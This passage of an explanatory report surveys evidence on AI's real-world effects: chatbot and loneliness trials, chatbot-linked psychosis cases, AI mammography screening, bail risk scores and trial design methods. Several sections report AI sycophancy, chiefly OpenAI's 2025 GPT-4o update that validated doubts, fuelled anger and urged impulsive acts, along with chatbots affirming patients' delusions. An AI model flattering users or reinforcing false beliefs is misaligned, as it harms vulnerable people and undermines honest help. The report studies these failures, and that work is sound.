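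Another approach is to match chatbot users with similar people. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a study of Reddit posts by users of Replika, a companion chatbot. Replika users wrote more about relationships than similar people did, but their posts also contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. In interviews, users of AI companions often said they had turned to them during loneliness, grief or relationship breakdown. Unless the matching accounted for such events, a bereavement or breakup could explain both why people started using the chatbot and why their posts showed more signs of distress.

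### The four-week ChatGPT study

Researchers from MIT and OpenAI ran one of the first large randomised studies of chatbots and loneliness. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned each person at random to one of three types of chatbot and one of three types of conversation, making nine groups:

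- The chatbot used text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice.
- The conversation was about anything the person liked, about a set personal topic, or about a set non-personal topic.

The study had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT was better or worse than not using it. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

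People who used either voice ended the study slightly less lonely and slightly less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people who used text, after adjustment for time spent chatting. People given personal topics ended slightly lonelier but slightly less dependent than people who chose their own topics.

The best-known result is that people who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier at the end, socialised less and were more dependent on it. But participants chose how much to use it, averaging from one minute to almost 28 a day, so this result is observational even though it comes from a randomised study. Fang and colleagues adjusted for loneliness at the start, which rules out the simplest form of reverse causation. Someone who lost a friend in the second week could still have talked to ChatGPT more and ended the month lonelier because of that loss.

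Adjusting for time also weakens the comparisons between types of chatbot, because the type affected how long people chatted. People with the engaging voice chatted for 6.2 minutes a day on average, compared with 4.4 for text. Suppose people who are becoming lonelier chat for longer, and the engaging voice makes everyone chat for longer. Among people who chat for six minutes a day, the text users would mostly be those becoming lonelier, while the voice users would be more typical. The voice would then look beneficial even if it had no effect on loneliness. Comparing the whole groups without adjusting for time avoids this problem.

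### Taking the chatbot away

A later experiment did include people who went without AI. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks.

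Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than the others by 0.10 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. They also met more people in person, and some described asking friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have put to AI. Stopping had no significant effect on their emotional state or broader well-being. Two weeks after the experiment, they were still less lonely than the others, by 0.16 standard deviations.

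People who had used AI for more time each day didn't benefit more from stopping. If longer daily use were making people lonelier, heavy users should have gained more from giving it up, so this is some evidence against the link that Fang and colleagues found being causal. It isn't conclusive, because participants estimated their own use and all of them used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. People with older accounts did benefit more.

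Dropout may also have biased the deactivation study. In the two-week group, 86% completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group, perhaps because the two-week group could earn a much larger bonus. If the less lonely members of the one-day group were more likely to drop out, abstinence would look better than it was. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates when they reweighted the data to account for dropout. They recruited only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so those most attached to it may be missing.

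### Trials that give people a chatbot

Trials that give people a chatbot have produced more favourable results, though these depend on what the chatbot is compared with. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) found that AI companions relieved loneliness about as well as interacting with another person. In UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 296 first-year students to spend two weeks texting another student, chatting with a supportive chatbot or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. The chatbot did no better than the journal on loneliness, but it did reduce negative mood, and the researchers stress that they found no evidence of harm.

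*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested Flourish, an app with an AI well-being coach, in a six-week trial at three US institutions and found gains in students' well-being. But Flourish is built around exercises from well-being research, so it may work differently from a general chatbot. On dependence, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared 21 days of Replika with 21 days of word games such as Wordle. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that a follow-up four weeks later found the word games more habit-forming.

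These results don't necessarily conflict with those of the deactivation study. Giving a chatbot to a student who seldom uses one adds an activity to the student's day, whereas people who lose a chatbot they have relied on for years may go back to asking colleagues and friends for help.

The chatbot's design also matters. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered a language model's internal workings to make it warmer and more eager for a relationship, or colder and more formal. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to different versions for four weeks of weekday conversations. The warmer versions made people sadder when conversations ended and more interested in AI companionship, but had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. About one additional person in every 23 given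 a warmer version instead of a colder one came to want the AI more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependence.

Kirk and colleagues also assigned the topic at random. People who discussed emotional matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. This could mean that emotional conversations did harm or that political ones did good. A separate group who had talked to the AI only once had about the same emotional health as the emotional group and worse emotional health than the political group, which hints that the political conversations did good. But they did not randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them, so they treat that comparison as suggestive.

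*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week experiment with 1,364 people. Users of a sycophantic chatbot, which readily affirmed what they thought, rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of a neutral one. The first group spent just as much time with other people as the second, so a company that checked only how long its users socialised would have missed the effect.

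None of these trials could reliably detect rare but severe harm. If a chatbot triggered a psychotic episode in one of every 10,000 users, a trial with 2,000 people would have about an 82% chance of including no such case.

### Case reports and lawsuits

Case reports are often the first evidence of a rare harm. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who came to a London hospital with hallucinations and delusions of grandeur. Her parents found thousands of messages with a chatbot, going back three months. When she asked about past lives, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. A dated log like this can show that a chatbot affirmed a vulnerable person's delusions, and whether it did so before or after symptoms appeared.

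A log can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. The girl also had a fever and had not slept, and her doctors investigated physical causes. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man whose doctors had diagnosed psychosis before he began spending most evenings with a chatbot. The chatbot could not have caused the original illness, but it could have prolonged it. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the doctors considered the chatbot one of several factors and not the main cause.

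Together, such reports make it credible that a person can start to believe something false, the chatbot can agree, and the belief can then harden. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, argues that this evidence can suggest mechanisms but can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. The case for causation would be stronger if a patient's symptoms repeatedly returned with chatbot use and faded without it.

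We can learn almost nothing from case reports about how often chatbots cause psychosis. Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin (2026), in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, analysed 35 reported cases in which psychotic symptoms began or got worse around the time of chatbot use. Suppose 20 in every 100,000 people develop psychosis each year for reasons unrelated to chatbots. Among 800 million users, that would be 160,000 new cases a year, many with delusions in their chat logs, even if chatbots were harmless. If chatbots raised the risk by just 5%, they would cause 8,000 more. The 35 reports are compatible with either possibility. Doctors also have more reason to publish a striking case of harm than one in which a chatbot calmed somebody down.

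Lawsuits have similar strengths and limits. Kirk and colleagues note that families have sued AI companies after the deaths of young users. A court can order a company to produce chat logs and internal documents that researchers never see, and these may show that staff knew of a danger. But a verdict concerns one person, and lawsuits come mostly from families who discovered the conversations and found a lawyer willing to take the case. If a case settles, the court may never decide whether the chatbot caused the death.

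### Searching hospital records

Unlike collections of case reports, hospital records cover a known total of patients, so researchers can calculate how often a problem is recorded. Aarhus University's *New research* describes how researchers there searched the records of nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". They found 38 patients, about 0.07%, whose chatbot use seemed to have made their condition worse, most often by reinforcing delusions.

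*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) found 28 cases of psychosis that chatbot use had apparently worsened among 215,712 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in the United States, or 0.013%. The chatbot seemed to have amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and to have triggered symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. Most of these patients were thus already unwell or becoming unwell, which fits both the idea that chatbots make psychosis worse and the idea that people with psychosis bring their delusions to chatbots.

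Of the 28 patients, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of another 17 patients whose chatbot use was unrelated to their symptoms. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in the illness. Doctors may also ask more questions about recent habits when a patient first becomes psychotic, and so record more chatbot use.

Bergson and colleagues write that their 0.013% from Vanderbilt "converges" with OpenAI's 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages, but the similarity is not evidence that either estimate is right, because they are defined so differently. The Vanderbilt figure is a share of psychiatric patients over more than three years, counting only cases in which staff wrote down that a chatbot had made things worse. OpenAI's figures include anyone whose messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever the cause.

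Both hospital searches depend on what staff wrote down. If staff noted only one in ten relevant cases, the true rate at Vanderbilt would be 0.13%. In Denmark, the number of relevant notes rose over time, and the researchers think this was partly because staff had become more aware of chatbots. The Danish search also found 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed helpful, such as for company or to understand their symptoms. Staff probably had less reason to mention such uses, so comparing the 38 with the 32 doesn't show whether chatbots did these patients more harm than good.

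## What randomised studies can establish

In the driving and chatbot records, people chose when to use the system, and their reasons for using it could also affect how they fared. In a randomised study, chance determines who gets the system, regardless of how ill a patient is or how lonely a user feels. The two groups are therefore alike on average, even in ways that nobody recorded.

In the hospital example from the first section, doctors used an AI tool mostly on routine cases. The tool appeared to halve the rate of harm, although it raised every patient's risk by one percentage point. Suppose the hospital had assigned the tool by lottery instead:

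| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Routine patients | 125 harmed of 5,000 (2.5%) | 75 harmed of 5,000 (1.5%) |
| Complicated patients | 375 harmed of 5,000 (7.5%) | 325 harmed of 5,000 (6.5%) |
| All patients | 500 harmed of 10,000 (5%) | 400 harmed of 10,000 (4%) |

The bottom row now shows the true effect, +1 point, and the hospital doesn't need to know which cases were complicated. A lottery can still produce unequal groups by chance, but large differences become less likely as the sample grows.

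A trial like this estimates the deployment effect, which may be different in a hospital with other doctors or patients. It doesn't measure the unaided error rate, because doctors still catch some of the tool's mistakes.

### Choosing what to randomise

| Design | What chance decides | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Individual trial | Which patients or users get the system | How does getting the system change a person's outcome? |
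| Cluster trial | Which hospitals, courts or cities get it | What happens when a whole institution adopts it? |
| Stepped rollout | The order in which sites get it | What does adoption do, if every site will get it eventually? |
| Holdout group | Who goes without a system already in general use | Is the system still helping? |
| Random suppression of alerts | Which alerts staff see | Does showing an alert help the patient? |
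| Random encouragement | Who gets a prompt to use an optional tool | How does the tool affect people who use it because of the prompt? |

Cluster trials need more patients than trials that randomise individuals, because patients in the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes. To estimate the effective sample size, researchers usually divide the number of patients by 1 + (patients per hospital − 1) × the correlation between outcomes within a hospital. With 1,000 patients in each of 20 hospitals and a correlation of only 0.01, the 20,000 patients provide about as much information as 1,820 patients with independent outcomes.

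In a stepped rollout, the analyst should compare sites with and without the system in the same month. Months with the system come later on average, so comparing all months with the system to all months without it would make any improvement that was happening anyway look like an effect of the system.

Randomly hiding some alerts can also reveal how accurate a model is when successful treatment obscures its accuracy. In the earlier example of a self-defeating prediction, a model flagged 200 patients. Without treatment, 100 of them would have had the event, but only 60 did. If the hospital had hidden the alerts for a random half of these patients, and that half had gone untreated, about 50 of them would have had the event, compared with about 30 of the 100 whose alerts doctors saw. The hospital could then have estimated that showing an alert cut the risk by about 20 percentage points, and that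 the model's positive predictive value without treatment was about 50%.

### Analysing people by assigned group

People in a trial don't always do what the lottery assigned. Suppose doctors in the hospital trial leave the tool switched off for complicated patients. The group assigned to the tool then has 125 + 325 = 450 harmed patients (4.5%), compared with 400 (4%) in the other group. An analyst who kept only the patients on whom doctors used the tool would compare 2.5% with 4% and conclude that the tool prevents harm. This comparison is confounded again because it leaves the complicated patients out of only one group.

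The standard remedy, intention-to-treat analysis, compares all patients according to the group they were randomly assigned to. Here it gives +0.5 points, the effect of making the tool available. Doctors used the tool on half of the patients, so dividing by 50% gives the effect on those patients, +1 point. The division is valid only if being assigned to the tool doesn't affect patients on whom doctors don't use it.

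Random encouragement relies on the same calculation. Suppose a company emails a random half of its inactive users, and this raises chatbot use from 10% to 20% and distress from 8.0% to 8.1%. Dividing the 0.1-point rise in distress by the 10% of people whom the email persuaded gives an estimated effect on them of one percentage point. But the trial has to detect the 0.1-point difference, which takes about 100 times as many people as detecting a one-point difference.

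A Dutch breast cancer screening trial called DENSE, which did not involve AI, shows how much a result can depend on which groups are compared. The trial randomly invited some women to have an extra MRI scan. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* reports that interval cancers, which appear between screenings, were 50% less common among invited women than among those not invited, and over 80% less common among women who had the scan. Only the 50% figure compares groups formed by chance. Women chose whether to accept the invitation, and those who did may have had a different risk from those who declined. The four-week ChatGPT study's comparison of heavy and light users had the same weakness.

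### Two studies of AI in breast screening

Two large studies tested whether AI helps radiologists find breast cancer. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of one of them, MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read every mammogram in the group screened without AI. In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10, and only those scoring 10 went to two radiologists. This cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

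The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, since many of these are cancers that screening missed. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives group sizes of 53,043 and 52,872, which works out to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. The researchers wanted to rule out a 20% increase and narrowly did, but the data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial would have needed about 590,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real 12% reduction.

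Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Most of the gain in sensitivity came from finding more cancers at screening (6.4 per 1,000 women instead of 5.0). The AI group also had fewer interval cancers, but with the other group's rate of 1.76 per 1,000, its sensitivity would still have been 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.76), or 78%.

Finding more cancers helps only if they would have caused harm later. Some would never have caused symptoms, and diagnosing those is called overdiagnosis. Reassuringly, sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are more likely to be harmless.

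In the German study, PRAIM, radiologists chose for themselves when to use AI. The study included 461,818 women at 12 sites (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers had used the AI software.

While collecting the data, the researchers learned that this choice often depended on the AI's prediction. The software tagged examinations it classified as clearly normal, and radiologists could see the tags before deciding how to read them. Some read the tagged examinations in the AI software and the rest in their usual program, partly because the usual program had better tools for inspecting suspicious images. This left more cancers to find in the group without AI. Eisemann and colleagues call this "severe selection bias",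 and they had to change their analysis plan because of it.

For each examination, the researchers estimated the probability, p, that radiologists would read it with AI, based on its tag and which radiologists read it. They then used overlap weighting, which gives each examination read with AI a weight of 1 − p and each of the others a weight of p. Suppose one pair of radiologists used AI for 900 of 1,000 tagged examinations, so p is 0.9. The 900 have a total weight of 900 × 0.1 = 90, and the other 100 have a total weight of 100 × 0.9 = 90. After weighting, both groups have the same mix of tags and readers.

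| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 | +7.7% |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% |
| Recalls for more tests, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 | +15.8% |
| Recalls for more tests, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% |

The adjustment more than doubled the apparent gain in cancers found and turned a large rise in recalls into a slight fall. The confidence interval for the adjusted gain, 5.7% to 30.8%, accounts for chance but not for bias from any reasons for choosing AI that the adjustment left out.

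Eisemann and colleagues checked for such reasons with a placebo analysis, in which no effect should appear. It gave a difference of 0.8%, but the interval ran from −9.9% to +11.6%, so it could have missed a substantial bias. The groups may also still have differed. Among examinations without a normal tag, 3.7% in the AI group were suspicious enough to trigger the software's strongest warning, compared with 3.3% in the other group. The software scored all examinations in both groups, so its use can't explain the gap. Differences between radiologists might explain it, and the analysis adjusts for those. If they don't, the comparison is slightly biased in AI's favour.

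The Swedish trial provides stronger evidence than the German study because its result doesn't depend on a model of how radiologists choose their software. Both studies found more cancers with AI, which makes the German result more believable, although the products and procedures differed. Overdiagnosis is a greater concern in the German study because it doesn't yet have figures for interval cancers, and in-situ cancers made up about 0.6 of the one extra cancer it found per 1,000 women.

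Neither study shows how the AI would do alone. In the German AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers in examinations that the software had tagged as normal. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the tagged examinations, screening with AI would still have found 16.7% more cancers than screening without it. However, the calculation can't include cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed.

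### Whether a risk score improves judges' decisions

More accurate advice doesn't help if people ignore it or follow it in the wrong cases. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) tested this in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment uses a person's age and criminal history to score their risks of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A separate formula turns the scores into a recommendation.

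A court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived, and the judge saw the assessment only if the number was even. Prosecutors couldn't influence the numbers, so the assignment was effectively random. In the first 1,891 cases, the judge released 74.4% of people without cash bail after seeing the assessment and 74.8% without seeing it. The share arrested for a new crime was 27.3% with the assessment and 28.0% without it. The assessment may have made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for high-risk men, but the evidence for this comes from small subgroups in preliminary data.

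A judge could make better decisions without changing the overall release rate, by releasing different people. Selective labels make this hard to check, because nobody knows how people given cash bail would have behaved without it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) show in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that randomisation solves this problem for comparisons between the two groups.

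Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants, and B of them would come to court if released without bail. Nobody knows B, but random assignment makes it the same in both groups on average.

| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Released and missed court | 140 | 120 |
| Released and came to court | 560 | 580 |
| Given bail, but would have come anyway | B − 560 | B − 580 |
| Wrong decisions (top and bottom rows) | B − 420 | B − 460 |

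The advice prevents 40 wrong decisions, whatever B is. The method assumes that advice affects defendants only through the judge's decision. It would fail if the judge told defendants their scores and this changed their behaviour.

With the real data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in wrong decisions, although the judge agreed with the advice more often after seeing it (75.5% of cases, compared with 69.9% otherwise).

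The trial also offers some evidence about what would happen if the recommendation replaced the judge. A judge made every decision in the trial, so the data give only a range of possible error rates for the recommendation alone. That range was narrow enough to show that replacing the judge would lead to more unnecessary cash bail. The recommendation called for cash bail in about 37% of cases, whereas the judge acting alone required it in 25%. Llama 3, a language model from 2024, was also harsher than the judge, but that result is weak evidence about current models.

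A later trial of the same assessment in Utah, analysed in *Triage Score*, covered 9,855 cases and found a different pattern. It randomised by defendant, so a person arrested again stayed in the same group. Judges released 24% of people without cash bail when they saw the assessment and 18% when they didn't. Utah's judges were harsher than the recommendations, while the Wisconsin judge was more lenient, so the same advice could make Utah's judges more lenient and the Wisconsin judge harsher.

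Whether the change in Utah was an improvement depends partly on values. The advice looks better the more weight someone gives to the cost of cash bail. The judgement also depends on how bad they think it is to detain a person who would have stayed out of trouble. More data would clarify the effects of the advice, but couldn't determine how many unnecessary detentions are worth accepting to prevent one crime.

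### Assigning predictions at random

Gower-Winter and Krempl test whether predictions change outcomes by randomising the predictions. For each case, a random draw chooses one of two predictions, such as "will default" or "won't default", and people act on it. A real model's predictions wouldn't work for this test, because people with a high predicted risk should have more bad outcomes even if nobody acts on the prediction.

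Their formula for the number of cases needed in each group is:

N = χ² × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

Here a and b are the outcome rates under the two predictions, and χ² is 3.841 for the usual 5% significance threshold. For rates of 10% and 12%:

N = 3.841 × (0.44 − 0.0484) / 0.0008 ≈ 1,880

A study of that size has only about an even chance of detecting the difference. The formula gives the sample size at which an observed difference of exactly two points would just reach the threshold for significance. Even if the true difference is two points, the observed difference will fall below that by chance about half the time, and the result won't be significant. Each group needs about 3,840 cases for the conventional 80% chance of detection, called 80% power. The same caution applies to the figures from this formula in the section on retraining.

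Gower-Winter and Krempl tried the method on data from a Japanese fashion website that had placed recommended items in random positions. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. They detected an effect of position on clicks in the men's section but not in the women's. The effect was so small that tests on random samples of 100,000 from the men's data detected it only 52% of the time.

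The method can also miss large effects that cancel out. If a prediction raises the risk by five points for half the people and lowers it by five for the rest, the average doesn't change. An unchanged average therefore doesn't prove that predictions have no effect, although a change in the average is good evidence that they do.

Random predictions are also hard to justify when people could get hurt, since a doctor might act on a randomly generated forecast of death. Hiding some of a real model's alerts avoids giving anyone false information. Gower-Winter and Krempl suggest that if an effect is too subtle for affordable and ethical tests to detect, it may be wrong to deploy a model at all unless another method can detect it.

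### Rare harms and harms that cancel out

As with the chatbot trials, a randomised study can easily have no participants who experience a rare harm. If none of n participants experience it, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n, or 15 in 10,000 for a trial of 2,000 people.

Detecting an increase in a rare harm takes far more people. For rates p and q, the number needed in each group for 80% power is approximately:

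n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

To detect a system that doubles a risk from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000, a trial would need about 235,000 people per group. Even then, there would be only about 24 expected cases in the group without the system and 47 in the group using it. A company with hundreds of millions of users could easily enrol enough people, but it would have more trouble finding out which of them went to hospital.

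Average effects can also hide harm to individuals. If a trial finds that 4% of patients come to harm with a tool and 4% without it, the tool may have affected nobody, or it may have saved 4% of patients and harmed a different 4%. The trial can't distinguish between these possibilities because each patient is observed under only one condition. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies this problem for software that gives an expert a shortlist and requires a choice from it. The paper defines harm as a case where the expert would have been right alone but was wrong with the shortlist.

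Estimating how often this harm occurs requires further assumptions. Straitouri and colleagues assume that a shorter list never makes an expert miss a correct answer that is still on it. Harm then occurs only when the list leaves out a correct answer that the expert would have chosen alone, and researchers can count those cases before anyone uses the software. The assumption is plausible, but no experiment can verify it. In Straitouri and colleagues' tests, the settings that most improved average accuracy could also cause more of this harm.

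### Spillover, volunteers and new versions

Randomising patients doesn't prevent interference, where one patient's treatment affects another's outcome. For example, a tool that moves some patients up the queue for a scan can make others wait longer. Suppose patients wait ten hours on average, and a hospital uses the tool for a random half of them. Their average wait falls to eight hours, but everyone else's rises to twelve. The trial finds a four-hour advantage, although the average wait across all patients is still ten hours. Randomly assigning whole hospitals to use the tool or not would show that it saves no time overall.

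Spillover can also hide an effect. In Wisconsin, the same judge decided cases with and without the assessment. If the judge learned from it to pay more attention to missed court dates, and did so in every case, the two groups would have looked more alike.

Randomisation makes the two groups in a trial comparable with each other, but it doesn't make them representative of people outside the trial. If a chatbot safeguard lowers distress by two points among the 10% of users who volunteer for studies and raises it by one point among the rest, a trial of volunteers will show a benefit even though the safeguard raises average distress across all users. People can also be excluded for technical reasons. The software in Utah couldn't score people with certain out-of-state criminal records, so the trial provides little evidence about them.

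The system may also change before the results arrive. The German screening study updated its AI models three times in under two years. The Swedish trial tested version 1.7 of a program called Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares it with version 2.1 on past Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers. A hospital that installs the newer version today can expect results similar to the trial's, but the trial didn't test that version.

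### When the test measures the wrong outcome

A well-run trial can correctly answer the wrong question. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the new version was too agreeable, which included validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

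Before launch, OpenAI ran A/B tests of the update, showing different versions to different users, and people rated the new version favourably. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that the company went ahead because of those ratings, although some expert testers had found the model slightly "off". Nobody had explicitly asked the testers to look for sycophancy.

The ratings may well have accurately reflected what users liked, since people often like flattery, but it was a mistake to treat them as a measure of whether the update was good for users. OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

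A better test would have run for longer and measured other outcomes, such as users' satisfaction with real-world social contact, which Ibrahim and colleagues measured in their three-week experiment. But long tests are hard to fit into chatbot development because companies update their models often. Willison (2025) notes that ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had received five major updates since its launch.

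### The ethics of withholding a tool

The main ethical objection to randomisation is that some people go without something that might help them. If AI finds 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, as in Sweden, then screening a holdout group of 10,000 women without AI would miss about 14 cancers that it could have found with AI. Eisemann and colleagues already call for "urgent efforts" to bring AI into screening guidelines. A doctor who shares their view could reasonably refuse to withhold AI just to measure its benefit more precisely.

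The objection is weaker when nobody knows whether a tool helps. The radiotherapy model described earlier seemed accurate while its use led to deaths, and a holdout group would have exposed the problem. Giving everyone an untested tool is also an experiment, but it has no comparison group. A hospital that refuses to randomise has to rely on weaker evidence, such as comparing outcomes before and after launch, or comparing patients just above and just below an alert threshold.

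Sometimes randomisation doesn't increase the average wait for access. If a hospital group can train staff at only two sites a month, some sites have to wait anyway, and a lottery is at least as fair as most other ways to set the order. A hospital can also randomly hide only borderline alerts, where doctors disagree about whether to act, and always show the most urgent ones. The result would then apply only to borderline cases.

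Another option is to randomise for a short time after each important update. This limits how long anyone goes without the tool and tests the version people are using. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* that conventional trials are too slow and rigid for models that keep changing. They recommend continuous monitoring, with rules about which warning signs should trigger a formal study. They also recommend adaptive trials, which can change as results come in, according to a plan agreed beforehand.

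The plan has to set strict rules for stopping the trial. If researchers check the results five times during a trial and stop as soon as a difference passes the usual 5% threshold, they have about a 14% chance of declaring an effect when there is none. Adaptive trials avoid this by requiring stronger evidence at each check. The Swedish screening trial shows why waiting can be worthwhile. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, an early analysis of about 80,000 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The analysis also came too early to measure interval cancers, which take up to two years to appear.

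Short trials work best for common outcomes that appear quickly. Suppose a hospital network sees 100,000 patients a month and withholds a tool from a random 5% of them. If the tool cuts a complication from 12% to 10%, the network would have an 80% chance of detecting this within about two weeks. If the tool instead raises a rare harm from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000, reaching the same chance of detection would take about 17 months. The network could combine results from several versions of the model to get enough cases, but the average might hide one dangerous version among several safe ones.

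## What can be learned without randomisation

AI systems are often already in use, without having been randomly assigned, by the time anyone asks whether they are safe. Analysts can then look for cases where something close to chance determined who got the system, or forecast what would have happened without it. Both methods rely on assumptions that the available checks can show to be wrong but can't prove right.

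### Comparing cases on either side of a threshold

Suppose a hospital's software sends an alert when a patient's predicted risk passes 40%. Patients at 39.9% and 40.1% are almost identical, but only the second group gets the alert, so a difference in their outcomes is probably due to the alert. Regression discontinuity estimates this difference by fitting one line to the outcomes below the threshold and another to those above it, then measuring the gap between the lines at the threshold.

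Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, applied this method to a state system that predicts each student's chance of graduating from high school on time. The system puts a margin of about 0.03 on either side of the predicted probability. It labels students high-risk if this whole range is below 0.785, low-risk if the whole range is above it, and moderate-risk otherwise. The state recommends that schools help high-risk students first.

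Fewer than 70% of high-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk students. A naive reading is that the high-risk label cost students at least 13 percentage points. Close to the threshold, the estimated effect was in the other direction:

| Distance from the threshold | Students | Effect of a high-risk label on graduation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.005 | 952 | +5.7 points | −4 to +15.5 |
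| Up to 0.01 (main analysis) | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 |
| Up to 0.02 | 3,461 | +2.4 points | −2.5 to +7.3 |

The label may therefore have helped, but the data are also consistent with no effect or a small harm. The method discards most of the data, because fewer than 1% of the about 215,000 students in the four year groups were close enough to the threshold for the main analysis.

The key assumption is that nothing else affecting graduation changes abruptly at the threshold. It would fail if teachers could move a favourite student's score across the threshold, or if another programme used the same one. Perdomo and colleagues looked for an unusual cluster of students on one side and found none. Students on the two sides also had similar attendance, family income and ethnic backgrounds. Another check is to change how close to the threshold students must be to be included. A wider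 band includes more students but makes the two sides less alike. Doubling the band halved the estimate, although chance could easily explain that.

The result applies only to students near the threshold, whose predicted chance of graduating was about 75%. Extra help might have a larger or smaller effect on students at 30%. The result also measures only the effect of the label, not of the whole system, because schools could see the scores of students on both sides of the threshold.

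Spillover could also exaggerate the effect, as with the queue for scans, if counsellors help students just below the line and give less help to those just above it as a result.

We also cannot tell why the effect was not larger. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that the state, which ran the system from 2012 to 2023, did not systematically record what schools did in response to the scores. Schools may have done little, or done a lot that didn't work.

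The system consistently underestimated students' chances of graduating. Self-defeating warnings could explain some of this, but most of the error was probably in the predictions from the start. Among white students with a predicted chance of about 35%, roughly 80% graduated. An effect of five or even 12 points is far too small to explain that 45-point gap, unless help worked much better for students further from the threshold.

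### Before and after a launch

If everyone gets a system at once, the simplest comparison is with the period before. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) examined COMPOSER, a sepsis model that went live in two San Diego emergency departments in December 2022. The model alerts nurses, who can then notify a doctor. The study compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 705 days before launch with 1,152 from the 145 days after.

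In-hospital deaths fell from 10.3% to 9.5%. But the period after launch ran from December to April, and patients with sepsis tend to do worse in winter. The researchers therefore used the earlier records to forecast what mortality would have been without the alert, allowing for the season, the number of patients, how ill they were and COVID-19 infections. The forecast was 11.4%, with an interval of 9.8% to 13.0%.

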